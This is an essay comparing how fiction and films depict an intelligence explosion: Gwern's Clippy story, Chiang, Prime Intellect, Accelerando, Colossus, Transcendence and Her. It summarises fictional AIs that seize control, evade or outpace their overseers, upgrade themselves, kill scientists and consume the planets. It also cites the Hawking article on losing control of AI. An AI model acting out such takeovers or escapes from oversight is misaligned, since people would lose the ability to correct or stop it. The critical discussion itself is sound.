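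Before that, the model mostly does things that human criminals already do, such as stealing money and breaking into badly maintained computers, but it does them everywhere at once and without sleeping. A government laboratory has a much larger AI called LevAIthan, which its builders have made safe by splitting it into parts and having people check the messages between them. LevAIthan detects the danger and tells its overseers to push the red button. They lack the authority, so they run the analysis again, and drones destroy the machine in the meantime. Readers can follow these events without superhuman insight, but they have to take the successor's intellect on trust, as they did Greco's, because Gwern doesn't include a proof when it finds a famous mathematical conjecture "obviously true".

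### Footnotes, arithmetic and fake thinking

Gwern relies mainly on research to make his story plausible. He says it uses only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. It includes both real systems, such as AlphaZero and GPT-3, and invented ones. He offers one version for uninterrupted reading and another with annotations and references to the literature, so that readers can check his sources.

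The links support individual steps better than the whole chain of events. For example, a paper may show that networks sometimes improve suddenly, but that doesn't make it likely that one would discover its own existence overnight in a routine experiment. One technically minded commenter asked why slightly less advanced models had not already taken over the world. On a discussion forum, the poster of *Clippy²* told readers that the story assumed only software that had already been invented and computing power that people already had. That claim is too strong, because HQU runs on a chip several generations ahead of anything available in 2022, researchers in the story have solved continual learning, and nanomachines exist by the end.

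Gwern's arithmetic is also only partly right. He compares half a billion devices working for seven days with one day on 4,096 chips, each worth eight devices. That is an increase of about 107,000 times, which he gives as 100,000. The original experiment was a hundredth the size of the largest AI runs, so the new total is a thousand times the size of those runs. He then concludes that humanity has done about 10 per cent of all the computing in the largest runs and Clippy the other 90. By the formula he gives in the same passage, humanity's share would be nearer 0.1 per cent. The mistake doesn't affect the plot, but it shows that figures can make a story feel rigorous even when nobody has checked them.

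Near the end, the narrator concedes that the successor doesn't really think. It only "fake-thinks" and takes "fake-actions", he explains, adding in brackets, "The deaths, however, are real." The joke is about critics who find the lack of a true mind reassuring. Chiang made a similar-sounding point in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, where he compared the idea that a language model might have feelings to the idea that a printer feels pain because it prints stickers reading "Baby don't hurt me". A better printer, he said, would be no closer to feeling anything. Chiang's point is about what a machine can feel and Gwern's is about what it can do, so a reader can accept both.

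### Prime Intellect's maker on a park bench

Much of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel Williams wrote in 1994, follows Lawrence, the programmer who made the machine of the title. Prime Intellect must obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. When its owners threaten to close the project, it studies some secret test data and discovers within a minute how to move matter at will. Lawrence realises what this could mean and tries to add three restrictions. The machine agrees not to alter people without their permission and not to read their minds at all, but it rejects a ban on using technology on their surroundings because that would conflict with the First Law. Lawrence, whose brain feels as if it were "submerged in molasses", slowly works out that the ban would stop the machine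 from helping patients in a hospital less than two kilometres away.

Williams also follows the machine as it tries to save a 106-year-old woman from a morphine overdose. It has to work out which organ is the liver and what doctors are doing with electrodes, and its reasoning is easy to follow because it starts out knowing so little. When the task proves too hard, it tries to save her by copying its circuits into a silicon crystal, and becomes nearly ten times as powerful in about twenty minutes. Greco only planned this kind of self-improvement. After the upgrade, Williams explains less of what the machine does. Lawrence, who has gone outside to sit on a bench, learns in conversation that it has "merely scanned the planet" and removed every radioactive element, nuclear weapons included. He could have tripped the circuit breakers in the basement while that might still have worked, but he loved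 what he had made.

### Chiang's case against self-improving machines

Thirty years after "Understand", Chiang wrote in *The New Yorker* that the singularity would probably never come. His essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), opens with St Anselm's eleventh-century argument that God must exist because God is the greatest being imaginable, and a being that did not exist would not be the greatest. Critics object that nobody can define a being into existence. Chiang thought Good's argument for the ultraintelligent machine had the same fault.

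He then asked what self-improvement would look like in people. Suppose someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise a person from 300 to 350, and the person with 350 could work out how to get to 400, and so on. Nothing like this happens at the IQ levels we can observe. Many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them can raise someone else from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still cannot fully explain its behaviour.

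Chiang's example was the compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers can feed an optimising compiler its own source code. The new copy runs faster but produces the same output, so a second round gains nothing. Someone has to have a new idea to make a better compiler. Chiang did accept that recursive self-improvement occurs in human civilisation as a whole, because millions of people build on each other's tools and discoveries, such as written numbers, while a single mind lacks that support, however clever it is.

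Chiang's examples suggest that a more capable mind may find the next step no easier, or may not find it at all. His comparison with people is the weaker argument, because engineers routinely copy software, change it and test a thousand versions by the morning, which nobody can do with a brain. His argument about civilisation is harder to answer, because no lone genius invented modern science. But if AI systems can do the work of a whole research community, they can make that kind of collective progress themselves. Gwern's model becomes dangerous in much this way, with a billion devices sharing what they learn.

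Bloggers replied to Chiang's essay within weeks. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger who claimed to know more about AI than the average person wrote that the essay showed a layman's understanding. *Until Its Time Comes*, on the website of the science fiction editor Jetse de Vries, accepts most of Chiang's arguments, including the one about civilisation, but rejects an assumption that its author thinks the whole essay depends on. It argues that there is more than one route to intelligence. If machines can take a route that people never took, human failures to raise IQ are a poor guide to what machines can do.

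Years later, someone who shared the essay on the discussion site Tildes, in the post *Why computers won’t make themselves smarter* (2026), found the argument "a bit surprising coming from the author of 'Understand'", but allowed that a person can imagine superintelligence without believing in it. The story and the essay may contradict each other less than they seem to, because Greco and Reynolds depend on a drug that other people developed, and neither gets as far as building his own successor.

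### Who the readers were

"Understand" appeared in the August 1991 issue of *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*, whose readers voted it the year's best novelette. Author Wars' *Understand* also lists nominations for a Hugo and a Locus award. BBC Radio 7 later broadcast a four-part reading, and Wikipedia's *Understand (story)* reports that a television version was announced in June 2024, with Gus Van Sant attached to direct. In an essay on Chiang's *Story Of Your Life*, Gwern praises him for taking premises such as intelligence enhancement seriously and extending them logically. "Understand" is also the first entry in the list of fiction about takeoff at the end of the Clippy story.

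Close readers have enjoyed "Understand" without believing it. In *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand*, written for a Bowdoin College course, a student liked the story but disputed that hormone K could produce such intelligence by adding synapses. The PhilArchive reader found the opening familiar and the ending "wickedly smart", and suspected that many of Chiang's admirers recognise themselves in Greco because they were once the cleverest child in the room and later met a rival like Reynolds.

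Gwern's readers were mostly people who already argued about AI. According to *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* as posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic, the story began as a reply in a discussion thread. Readers then discussed it in threads on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, two Reddit communities and Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Their criticism is valuable because they can spot a misused technical term, but their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the story would persuade someone new to the subject.

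Williams found his audience online as well. His novel was unpublished until 2002, when, according to Fandom's transhumanism wiki, the technology site Kuro5hin hosted it. The publisher's blurb on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* gives the release date as January 2003 and claims more than 10,000 downloads. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams recalled that hundreds of e-mails were still arriving some months later. By then other people had begun planning seriously for the kind of event he had invented. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he noted that Lawrence had not known about later research on goal systems that might have prevented some of his mistakes.

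In the MetaFilter thread *Story of Your Strife* (2021), one person enthusiastically agreed with the essay against self-improvement after reading only a description of it. The reply "thats exactly what an ai would say" received 39 favourites.

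## Accelerando and the family saga

In *Accelerando*, by the British science fiction writer Charles Stross, the intelligence explosion lasts most of a century and one family lives through it. The book follows Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan, while machines that begin as gadgets end up consuming the planets. Stross stays with people who are falling behind, whereas Chiang and Gwern stayed close to a single growing mind. He relies on readers already knowing that parents find their children's world a little strange. If the strangeness grows with each generation, readers can feel an acceleration even when they can't follow the technology.

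*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) combines nine stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* published between June 2001 and December 2004. It has three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", with three stories in each.

### What each generation finds normal

When the book opens, Manfred has just arrived in Amsterdam. He invents business ideas, patents them and gives the patents away. Grateful beneficiaries pay for his hotel and travel, so he never needs money. His glasses feed him the news and run software that thinks alongside him, and he lives "fifteen minutes into everyone else's future". Much of his life is still familiar. He has jet lag and eats cornflakes. His parents expected him to have a career and children, and he hasn't spoken to them for three years. His former fiancée, Pamela, works for the American tax authority and thinks he should come home and help support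 a country full of pensioners. Manfred doesn't want children because, he says, things change too fast for anyone to plan twenty years ahead. Three years later, he and Pamela are divorcing, and their unborn daughter is a frozen embryo. They have quarrelled over whether to screen her for genetic faults.

By the fourth story that daughter, Amber, is in her early teens and living on a ship near Jupiter. The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* reprints long extracts from this and later chapters. About half of Amber's thinking happens on processors outside her skull, and her implants feel as natural to her as fingers. At six she spoke nine languages, only two of them human. A year later her mother had a psychiatrist examine her for "speaking in synthetic tongues", and Amber found an untraceable phone and called her father. In the first story Manfred mocked NASA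 for wanting to send "canned primates" to Mars, and the narrator now uses nearly the same phrase for Amber and the other people orbiting Jupiter.

Amber then sends an uploaded copy of herself to a brown dwarf almost three light years away, in a starship the size of a Coke can. The outward journey takes nearly seven years. The narrator estimates that by the time the crew get home, civilisation will have changed as much as it did in the previous fifty thousand years. Amber ran away from an old-fashioned mother as a girl, and the copy that returns is hopelessly old-fashioned too, rather like the travellers in Vinge's bobbles. The Amber who stayed behind had a son, Sirhan, who is an adult when the returning copy meets him, and she has no memory of him.

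Sirhan lives in a city that hangs beneath a balloon in Saturn's atmosphere, and Stross explains life there through a list of frequently asked questions for new arrivals. Most arrivals are "resimulated", meaning that machines in the inner solar system have reconstructed historical people from their writings and their descendants' genes, then sent them to Saturn, where charities give them bodies. Food, housing and monster trucks are free. Anyone who suspects they are a fictional character must contact the city at once. Because the list is addressed to people from the past, readers learn about the city as a revived ancestor would, including that they should not sell their identity.

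In *Accelerando*, founding a limited liability company is a crime on Saturn. Stross doesn't stop to explain why, so only a reader who has followed the whole family will see the joke. In the second story, Manfred hides from Pamela's lawyers behind companies that own and direct one another under rules written in a programming language. By the sixth, self-aware corporations have pushed humanity aside. His grandson's society now forbids the sort of thing Manfred did to avoid a divorce settlement.

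The family's youngest member in the last story is a boy called Manni. Stross gives his age as about two hundred megaseconds, which is a little over six Earth years, though the narrator calls it seven.

### Forty-five thousand babies a day

Most of the stories include a short bulletin on the state of the solar system. The second story's bulletin begins with births: "Around the world, laboring women produce forty-five thousand babies a day". Together, the babies' brains have a processing power of 10²³ MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Factories produce thirty million microprocessors a day with the same total power, so machines have just caught up with newborns in the processing power added each day. One baby's brain is equivalent to about 670 chips.

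The narrator expects the singularity to follow once the solar system's processing power reaches 1 MIPS per gram of planetary mass. The planets weigh 2 × 10³⁰ grams, so the threshold is 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS, or about 900 billion human brains. Babies and chips together add 2 × 10²³ MIPS a day, and at that rate reaching the threshold would take ten million days, or about 27,000 years. Only repeated doubling could reach it in the roughly eleven years the narrator allows, and the doubling time does get shorter. The number of microprocessors doubles every fourteen months in the third story, and the number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or about 231 days, in the fourth.

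| Story | The family | The bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, "Troubadour" | Manfred dodges his divorce in Europe | New chips match the brainpower of newborn babies |
| 4th, "Halo" | Amber is a teenager near Jupiter | Processors outdo all human brains ten thousand times over |
| 5th, "Router" | Amber's copy travels to another star | Mercury has gone, and eight people in ten have joined the change |
| 8th, "Elector" | Sirhan's generation prepares to flee | More than half the planetary mass inside the asteroid belt is processors |

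The arithmetic is loose, since the fourth story's figures of 10³³ MIPS for machines and 10²⁸ for people make the machines a hundred thousand times as powerful, not ten thousand. The bulletins also include a limit on growth that simpler accounts of an explosion leave out. In the fifth story, growth stalls at about 1,000 MIPS per gram because nearly all the matter is locked inside planets. It can't resume until somebody dismantles the planets, which will take centuries or longer for the giant ones. This is one reason Stross's takeoff can last long enough for a grandson to grow up in it.

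Between bulletins, Stross fills his sentences with invented or specialised words. Manfred is a "pronoiac meme-broker" who expects trouble when the "legislatosaurus" wakes up. Readers can work out that the second term means a legislature as slow as a dinosaur, but Stross rarely explains his vocabulary. A reader who skips a paragraph and hopes to catch up later is much like Manfred, who has to absorb more than a megabyte of text a day to stay current.

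### The cat and the Vile Offspring

Aineko starts as Manfred's robot pet, a Sony cat that he improves in his spare time. In the online discussion *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, Stross (2003) explained the name as a pun on Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which he had turned into "AI Cat". Aineko purrs on a hotel pillow while Manfred has nightmares about Pamela, and readers can easily miss that part of his extended mind is running on its processors. The cat remains as people and upgrades come and go. In the last story it returns and asks Manni to take it to his father, first promising him a story and then threatening to rip his face off. Aineko is a superintelligence in disguise, and Vinge had listed such a disguise among the few ways to put a superintelligence in a story.

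The other superintelligences have no such disguise. People call the newest minds of the inner solar system the Vile Offspring. They descend from the uploads and companies of earlier chapters, and they are converting the planets into a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Nobody in the family ever understands them. The guide for new arrivals lists four guesses about why machines revive the dead, including revenge and "economic forgery", but says that nobody knows. One bulletin addresses the reader as "little tapeworm". It compares a worm's thousand neurons with a human's hundred billion, a ratio of one to a hundred million, and says that the new minds use billions of times the processing power of a human brain.

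The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists this as a way to avoid a direct portrait, because the witnesses stand outside the change and keep their "essential humanity". Unlike Vinge's Blight, the Vile Offspring do nothing a reader could follow. They are more like weather than like characters, which may be the right impression, but it leaves readers little to remember. A 2026 Mental Floss summary of the book mistakenly described them as an event called the "Vile Offense".

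### Does the method work?

The dense prose can make readers feel left behind, which suits the subject, but it is hardest in the opening chapters, when the machines are weakest. The later bulletins about dismantled planets are fairly easy to read. A reader who is lost on page ten is confused more by 2001's computer slang than by a takeoff. The distance between parent and child is a better gauge of the takeoff, because it widens at the right points in the story.

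A family saga works only if readers care about the grandchildren, which is harder when a grandmother exists in several versions. Maria (2009), in *Why you should read Charles Stross*, compared the later copies of the characters to the second half of *Wuthering Heights*, where a paler cast repeats the same drama. She found this less satisfying emotionally, though she thought it gave readers an intuitive grasp of questions such as whether they are still the person they were before puberty.

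Stross can keep an ordinary human point of view to the end only because the family runs away. In the eighth story, those who understand the danger argue about how far and how fast to flee, and by the ninth, people have settled around a distant brown dwarf. The book follows the family members who left, so it never shows what the Matrioshka brain is like from inside.

The LessWrong post argues that running probably wouldn't work, since a single expansionist faction of posthumans could overrun the refugees. One commenter recalled that, in the novel, the centre changes so fast that anyone who leaves, even briefly, returns to an economy they can't compete in, so its inhabitants never find a distant star worth the trip. The same commenter didn't believe this explanation, because traders could pass a claim on faraway resources along a chain of short contracts, each valuable to its holder at the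 time. The post's author asked why nobody would behave like the Pilgrims and prefer an empty solar system to the slums of a crowded one. These objections are strong because the explanation has to hold for every posthuman, and Stross says there are a great many kinds.

### Prizes and free copies

Several of the stories received award nominations before they became a book. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) lists Hugo nominations for "Lobsters", "Halo" and "Nightfall", and a British Science Fiction Association shortlisting for "Router". The book won the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel and reached the Hugo shortlist. Stross also released the novel free online. The licence listed on Creative Commons' *Accelerando* page lets anyone copy the text with credit, but not sell or alter it.

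The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), a reader's review from the summer the novel was published, notes that the novel's first few stories draw heavily on Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Book Review* (2009) found the novel "much, much easier to read" than Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and valued it for showing his ideas in everyday lives. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) admired it for the grand scale that people miss in modern science fiction. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a conversation about another book, Stross said that he wrote mainly for people who know computers and are interested in how "things get smarter", whereas traditional science fiction readers like things to go faster.

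Such readers could easily suppose Stross was a believer. A critic of the singularity writes on his blog, Soft Machines, that a friend gave him *Accelerando* as the definitive fictional treatment. He especially enjoyed the uploaded lobsters, which have their own colony on an asteroid by the third story, but he wondered afterward what Stross himself thought.

### "Santa Claus doesn't exist"

In a June 2011 essay, reprinted in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross said that readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to him assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". Extropians were an early movement of enthusiasts for technology that would transform human beings. Stross's short reply was that Santa Claus doesn't exist. He granted that he couldn't prove a singularity impossible, but gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely.

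The first concerns AI. Stross assumed that superintelligence would have to come through human-equivalent AI. He thought human-equivalent AI was unlikely because human intelligence grew out of a body that had to survive and reproduce. He argued that people want machines to work without laziness, moods or private ambitions, and don't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination. Society might also restrict research into conscious machines because of the question of whether switching one off is murder. He expected assistants whose sense of self centres on their owner, and thought such an assistant was no more likely to raise its own intelligence than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle".

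Uploading, his second subject, seemed possible to him, but he expected a religious war over it, because a working upload would imply that the dead are simply gone. He also doubted that a mind shaped by a body would cope well without one. His third argument concerns the idea that we already live in a simulation made by our descendants. He pointed out that nobody inside could test this, and that anyone able to run such a simulation would probably have better things to do than study ancestors as primitive as us.

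*Accelerando* is consistent with the second argument, because billions of its people refuse to upload and their leaders call the uploads soulless. It contradicts the third, since the Vile Offspring spend enormous resources reviving primitive ancestors. Stross evidently thought this worked as a joke in a novel but was unlikely to happen.

In *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers would accept that designers will leave out human failings, but that this has little bearing on when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. One commenter on the essay complained that Stross had dealt only with AI built on a human template. Another said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-willed AI tomorrow if they could.

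The first argument holds only if nearly everyone wants a servant without ambitions and such a servant has no reason to improve itself. Neither condition seems safe to assume. An assistant that wants nothing for itself may still do its owner's work better if it becomes more capable. Stross's picture of obliging machines has held up better as a description of what customers buy. In the discussion thread *Accelerando (2005)*, which eamag opened in May 2026, one reader compared Manfred's glasses to the software agents that people already send on errands, and recalled how helpless he becomes when he loses the glasses.

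Stross was also less certain than his title implied. In a comment quoted under Hanson's reply, he said he wasn't convinced that the singularity would never happen, only "deathly tired of the cheerleader squad" asking him when they could upload. He had been more confident when *Accelerando* came out. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, a short article on the novel, quotes an interview from that time in which he took mature nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century as a given and saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains to computers. Enthusiasts therefore had some reason to think he believed in the novel's technology.

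### A fairly kind takeoff, or an extinction

They had less reason to think he was hopeful about it. The LessWrong post recommends the novel as a concrete picture of a world that many people imagine only vaguely, where no single AI takes over and a balance of power keeps something like an ordinary economy going. The post describes this outcome as unlikely, but calls the novel about as optimistic as such a world could plausibly be.

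Stross commented that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than that. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth story, he wrote, and the narrator is Aineko, who is neither a cat nor benevolent. The survivors in the final chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. In May 2026, posting as cstross in another discussion, he repeated the point and told readers never to let anyone call the book techno-optimistic or pro-AI. In a 2023 remark collected by Willison, he had already complained that rich technologists had mistaken dystopias for road maps.

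The bulletins give his reading some support. Their narrator addresses the reader as "human" in the second story and "little tapeworm" in the eighth, and calls people primates throughout, which suits a machine with a low opinion of its audience. The last chapter gives a first-time reader much less evidence for it. It describes human life around the brown dwarf as rich and endlessly varied, and says that the settlers' grandparents would mostly recognise them. The post's author, who had read the novel closely enough to make a long selection from it, admitted to having missed or forgotten that Aineko was the narrator. Yet the post had already called the survival of recognisable humans the hardest part of the story to believe, and by Stross's account they don't survive.

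## The films Colossus, Transcendence and Her

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *Transcendence* (2014) and *Her* (2013) try to show an intelligence explosion on screen. This is hard because a computer that has just doubled its ability looks the same as it did before. A novelist can slow the explosion down, summarise it or stop to do the arithmetic, as Vinge, Gwern and Stross did, but a film-maker has only about two hours. Many films avoid the difficulty by starting when the machine is already strong and going straight to the fight. These three show the growth mostly through the faces of people close to the machine: the man who designed it in *Colossus*, the woman married to it in *Transcendence* and the man in love with it in *Her*.

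### From the multiplication table to "finite absolutes"

Joseph Sargent directed *Colossus*, which is based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones. In the film, Dr Charles Forbin has built a computer to control America's nuclear weapons and sealed it inside a mountain in Colorado. He assures reporters that it cannot have original thoughts. Almost at once it announces that "there is another system", a Soviet counterpart called Guardian that the CIA had failed to identify.

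In *Colossus and the Singularity*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, Fehlinger (2001) picks out early signs of the computer's growth that are easy to miss and transcribes much of the dialogue. Forbin runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds of processor time, and it finishes in 6.45, at least 170 times faster. He tells the President that the computer's power has increased "about 200 fold". He adds that everything else works as expected except the part that simulates human learning, and that his staff have no complaints because the machine is doing its job. The President lets Colossus communicate with Guardian because he hopes to find out what the Soviets have built.

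The mathematicians Polster and Ross, in *Colossus*, a page of their website on mathematics in films, place the mathematics scene about 27 minutes into the film. Colossus starts by sending the multiplication table. The head of the CIA telephones to ask whether this is a joke, and Forbin tells him that it gets much more interesting when it starts dividing. In less than an hour the printout has reached calculus that is somehow "different". A programmer compares it to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. Taken literally, this means learning about ten million times as fast as a student, or ten times the speed of the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment.

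Forbin then has a colleague print what Colossus is sending. He admits it is "way beyond" him, "deep in finite absolutes". Another scientist says it is beyond human knowledge. Forbin disagrees, because people can go back over the printout line by line and perhaps learn something new. When the President calls, Forbin tells him that a few hours' study has already produced a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. Science seems to be advancing hundreds of years in seconds.

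Guardian starts on the same lesson. Colossus slows down until Guardian catches up, and then the two run through their formulas at the same pace. The mathematics stops abruptly, Colossus announces an "intersystem language", and both screens fill with text too small for the audience to read.

The scene works because it starts with the multiplication table, which every viewer learned at school. Far fewer can follow calculus, and nobody can follow finite absolutes, so viewers get lost at different points and then watch Forbin get lost too. Mathematics also suits the plot, since rival governments built the two machines in secret and the machines need a shared language. The humorous guide *Evil AI @ The Movies* calls mathematics their "mathematical interlingua".

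The script cannot supply superhuman mathematics. Fehlinger noticed that the formulas on the screens are mostly schoolbook trigonometry and first-year integrals, though the characters declare them beyond human knowledge. "Finite absolutes" is not a branch of mathematics. Chiang had the same problem with Greco's unwritten equation, but Sargent could cut from the screens to a room full of experts and show them losing their confidence.

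Fehlinger thought this was an intelligence explosion, and was surprised that he had not fully seen it on earlier viewings. Colossus cannot alter its own hardware at this stage, so he inferred that it must be rewriting its software, though nobody in the film says this. Late in the story it also sends out drawings for a much larger machine on Crete, which will take five and a half years to build and require moving half a million people. The feedback is therefore very fast while it needs only software and slows down once it needs construction, which is a more careful picture than many later films give.

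By then the story has become one about power. When the American and Soviet leaders cut the link, both computers launch missiles, and one destroys a Soviet oil field and the town beside it. Colossus later executes scientists who plot against it, merges with Guardian and tells the world by radio and television that it can have peace on the machine's terms. Fehlinger argued that each violent act answers a human provocation. That describes the plot fairly, but most of the provocations are attempts by people to regain control of their own weapons. Colossus is a good early example of misaligned AI because it prevents war, as it was built to do, but with consequences its makers never intended.

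Viewers have read the film differently. The online essay *Colossus* connects it to anxiety about networked computers, since it reached cinemas a few months after the first link on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the machine with the neurotic HAL of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and calls it an old-school AI, emotionless and arrogant. Fehlinger found the machine rather sympathetic, with a dry sense of humour. When Forbin undresses for its cameras and says he is naked as the day he was born, it replies that he was not born with a watch. Fehlinger expected a mainstream critic to see a parable about the Cold War or bureaucracy, and thought only readers like those on his list would take the AI at face value.

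Few people saw *Colossus* at the time. Fehlinger reports that executives at Universal disliked the bleak tone and held the film back for a year. It cost about $2 million, and the cinemas that *Variety* tracked took only $308,828. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* enjoyed its "surprising moments of humor and intelligence", and the film received a Hugo nomination.

### A husband on every screen

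*Transcendence*, the first film directed by the cinematographer Wally Pfister, had a far larger budget and a star, Johnny Depp. He plays Will Caster, an AI researcher who predicts that a sentient machine will bring about a singularity, which he calls "transcendence". Elon Musk appears as himself in the audience for Will's lecture. Anti-technology terrorists shoot Will with a radioactive bullet, which leaves him about a month to live. His wife Evelyn, also a researcher, uploads his mind into their project's quantum computer. Their friend Max doubts that the result is Will and wants to shut it down. Evelyn throws Max out, and when the terrorists come for the equipment, she connects the upload to the internet before they can stop her.

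The marriage helps make the takeoff believable. A committee of engineers would hesitate to give an untested mind access to the world's computers, but Evelyn does it in minutes because the request comes from her husband and a gang is on its way to kill him a second time. Vinge described economic and military pressures, and Pfister's film adds the possibility that somebody might release the machine out of love.

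Depp's face also means the script has much less to explain about a superhuman mind, because viewers assume they know what a husband wants. But the face cannot show the mind getting cleverer. Will talks in much the same way after he has taken over a desert town as he did just after the upload. The story jumps two years, and the audience sees a blind man regain his sight and tiny machines heal wounds and clean up pollution, but it does not see Will learn anything. In *Colossus* the audience at least sees experts struggle to read a printout.

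A bigger problem is that the marriage draws attention away from what the superintelligence will do. Evelyn and Max argue about whether the upload is really Will, but answering that would not settle whether it is dangerous. A faithful copy of a decent man might become dangerous once nobody could refuse him anything, and an impostor might be harmless. Evelyn does become frightened when she learns that Will can control the people his machines have healed, but the last scene returns to the romance, with Max explaining that Will did everything so that he and Evelyn could be together.

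Eden (2016), a researcher at the think tank Sapience Project, describes a related confusion in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers. Popular accounts mix up a singularity of AI, which writers usually imagine as a disaster, with one in which people enhance themselves, which they usually imagine as a paradise. *Transcendence* combines the two in one character, since Will is an enhanced man to Evelyn and an AI to Max. This creates a good quarrel, but it leaves viewers with an opinion about Will Caster rather than about whether to fear AI.

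The film also loses suspense because Pfister opens with the world already blacked out, so viewers know from the start that the machine will lose. Defeating it takes a computer virus, which Evelyn carries in her body, and an artillery attack on its power supply. The attack leaves Will with enough electricity to heal the dying Evelyn or to upload the virus, but not both. By this time he has spread himself through every networked computer in the world, so it is hard to believe that he would depend on one set of solar panels.

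### The article by Hawking and three colleagues

While *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used it to introduce a warning in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, as viewers of the film might be tempted to do, could be "our worst mistake in history".

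The four writers argued that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, so an explosive transition of the kind Good described is possible. They warned that superhuman machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In their view, the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They then asked readers to imagine an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, but they thought it was doing more or less this about AI, because only a few non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the matter.

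The article doesn't discuss the size of each step, which is the weak point in Good's argument, and it has very little about the film. The four allow that an explosion "might play out differently from in the movie" but do not explain how. They wanted the audience that a Hollywood release brings, but took almost all of their argument from Good and Vinge. Russell was blunter elsewhere, calling some technical aspects of the film "a non-starter" while accepting superhuman AI as a real possibility.

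The film was a poor way to deliver the warning, because most critics disliked it. They complained mainly about its logic and storytelling. Michael Atkinson of *Sight & Sound* found "vast plot holes" and thought the film too timid to do justice to its large ideas. Richard Roeper was one of the few to praise it without reservation, and gave it an A. The film cost at least $100 million to make and grossed $103 million worldwide. Cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, so the studio lost money, perhaps about $35 million.

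### 8,316 other conversations

In Spike Jonze's *Her*, nobody sets out to build a superintelligence, and most of the characters never realise they are living through a takeoff. Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) writes personal letters for people who cannot write their own. Lonely and about to divorce, he buys a new operating system that adapts to its owner. It speaks with Scarlett Johansson's voice and names itself Samantha after reading a book of baby names in a fraction of a second. It first goes through several thousand of his old e-mails and suggests keeping about 86.

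At this stage Samantha is superhuman only in speed, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, and the story is an ordinary romance in which one partner is unsure of herself. Samantha coaxes Theodore into a blind date, becomes his lover through conversation alone, and worries about having no body. Theodore's former wife is appalled that he is in love with a computer, and an attempt to use a human stand-in for Samantha ends badly.

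The balance between Samantha and Theodore then shifts. On a picnic with another couple, she says she used to mind not having a body but is now glad, because she isn't stuck in something that is going to die. The others laugh awkwardly. Later, on holiday with Theodore, she introduces a new friend, an artificial version of the philosopher Alan Watts that a group of operating systems has built. She and Watts politely ask Theodore to excuse them so they can talk without words. He is jealous, as he might be of a cleverer man, and seems not to notice that the machines are now designing other machines.

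The decisive scene of *Her* takes place on the steps of a subway station. Samantha has stopped answering, and Theodore has run through the streets in a panic. When she comes back, she explains that she and other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them process without matter. People walk past him, talking happily to their own devices. He asks whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him, and whether she is in love with any of them. She says she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

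The number of Samantha's conversations hurts because everyone knows what it is to want somebody's whole attention. Few viewers would have felt anything if Jonze had given her speed in operations per second. The number also measures her capacity. A person who gave each of the 8,316 one hour, for sixteen hours a day, would need about seventeen months to talk to them all. Samantha talks to them all without Theodore ever having felt neglected. She insists that loving the others makes her love him more, and nothing in the film contradicts her, but he can't feel the truth of this, just as he couldn't join in the talk with Watts.

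When Samantha leaves, she compares their relationship to a book she deeply loves but now reads so slowly that "the spaces between the words are almost infinite". The image shows the audience how a difference in speed would feel to the faster mind. A half-second pause in Theodore's speech would last nearly six days for a mind running a million times as fast as a human one. Samantha cannot tell him where the operating systems are going because it would be too hard to explain. Vinge advised writers to keep supermen offstage, and Jonze goes further by keeping Samantha's voice close to the microphone for two hours while everything superhuman about her happens offstage.

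This is probably the best solution in the three films, but it depends on the machines' goodwill. They harm nobody, need nothing that people have, and leave. Theodore learns about the takeoff too late to make any decision about it, and the film leaves out the engineers or officials who might have had one to make. The company that sold the operating systems is little more than a name.

### What the critics saw

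*Her* did much better than *Transcendence* with critics and juries. It was nominated for five Academy Awards, including best picture, and won for original screenplay. But audiences polled by CinemaScore as they left the cinema gave the two films adjacent grades.

| Film | Budget | Box office | Favourable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | CinemaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | $2 million | $308,828 in tracked cinemas | 88% of 8 | None |
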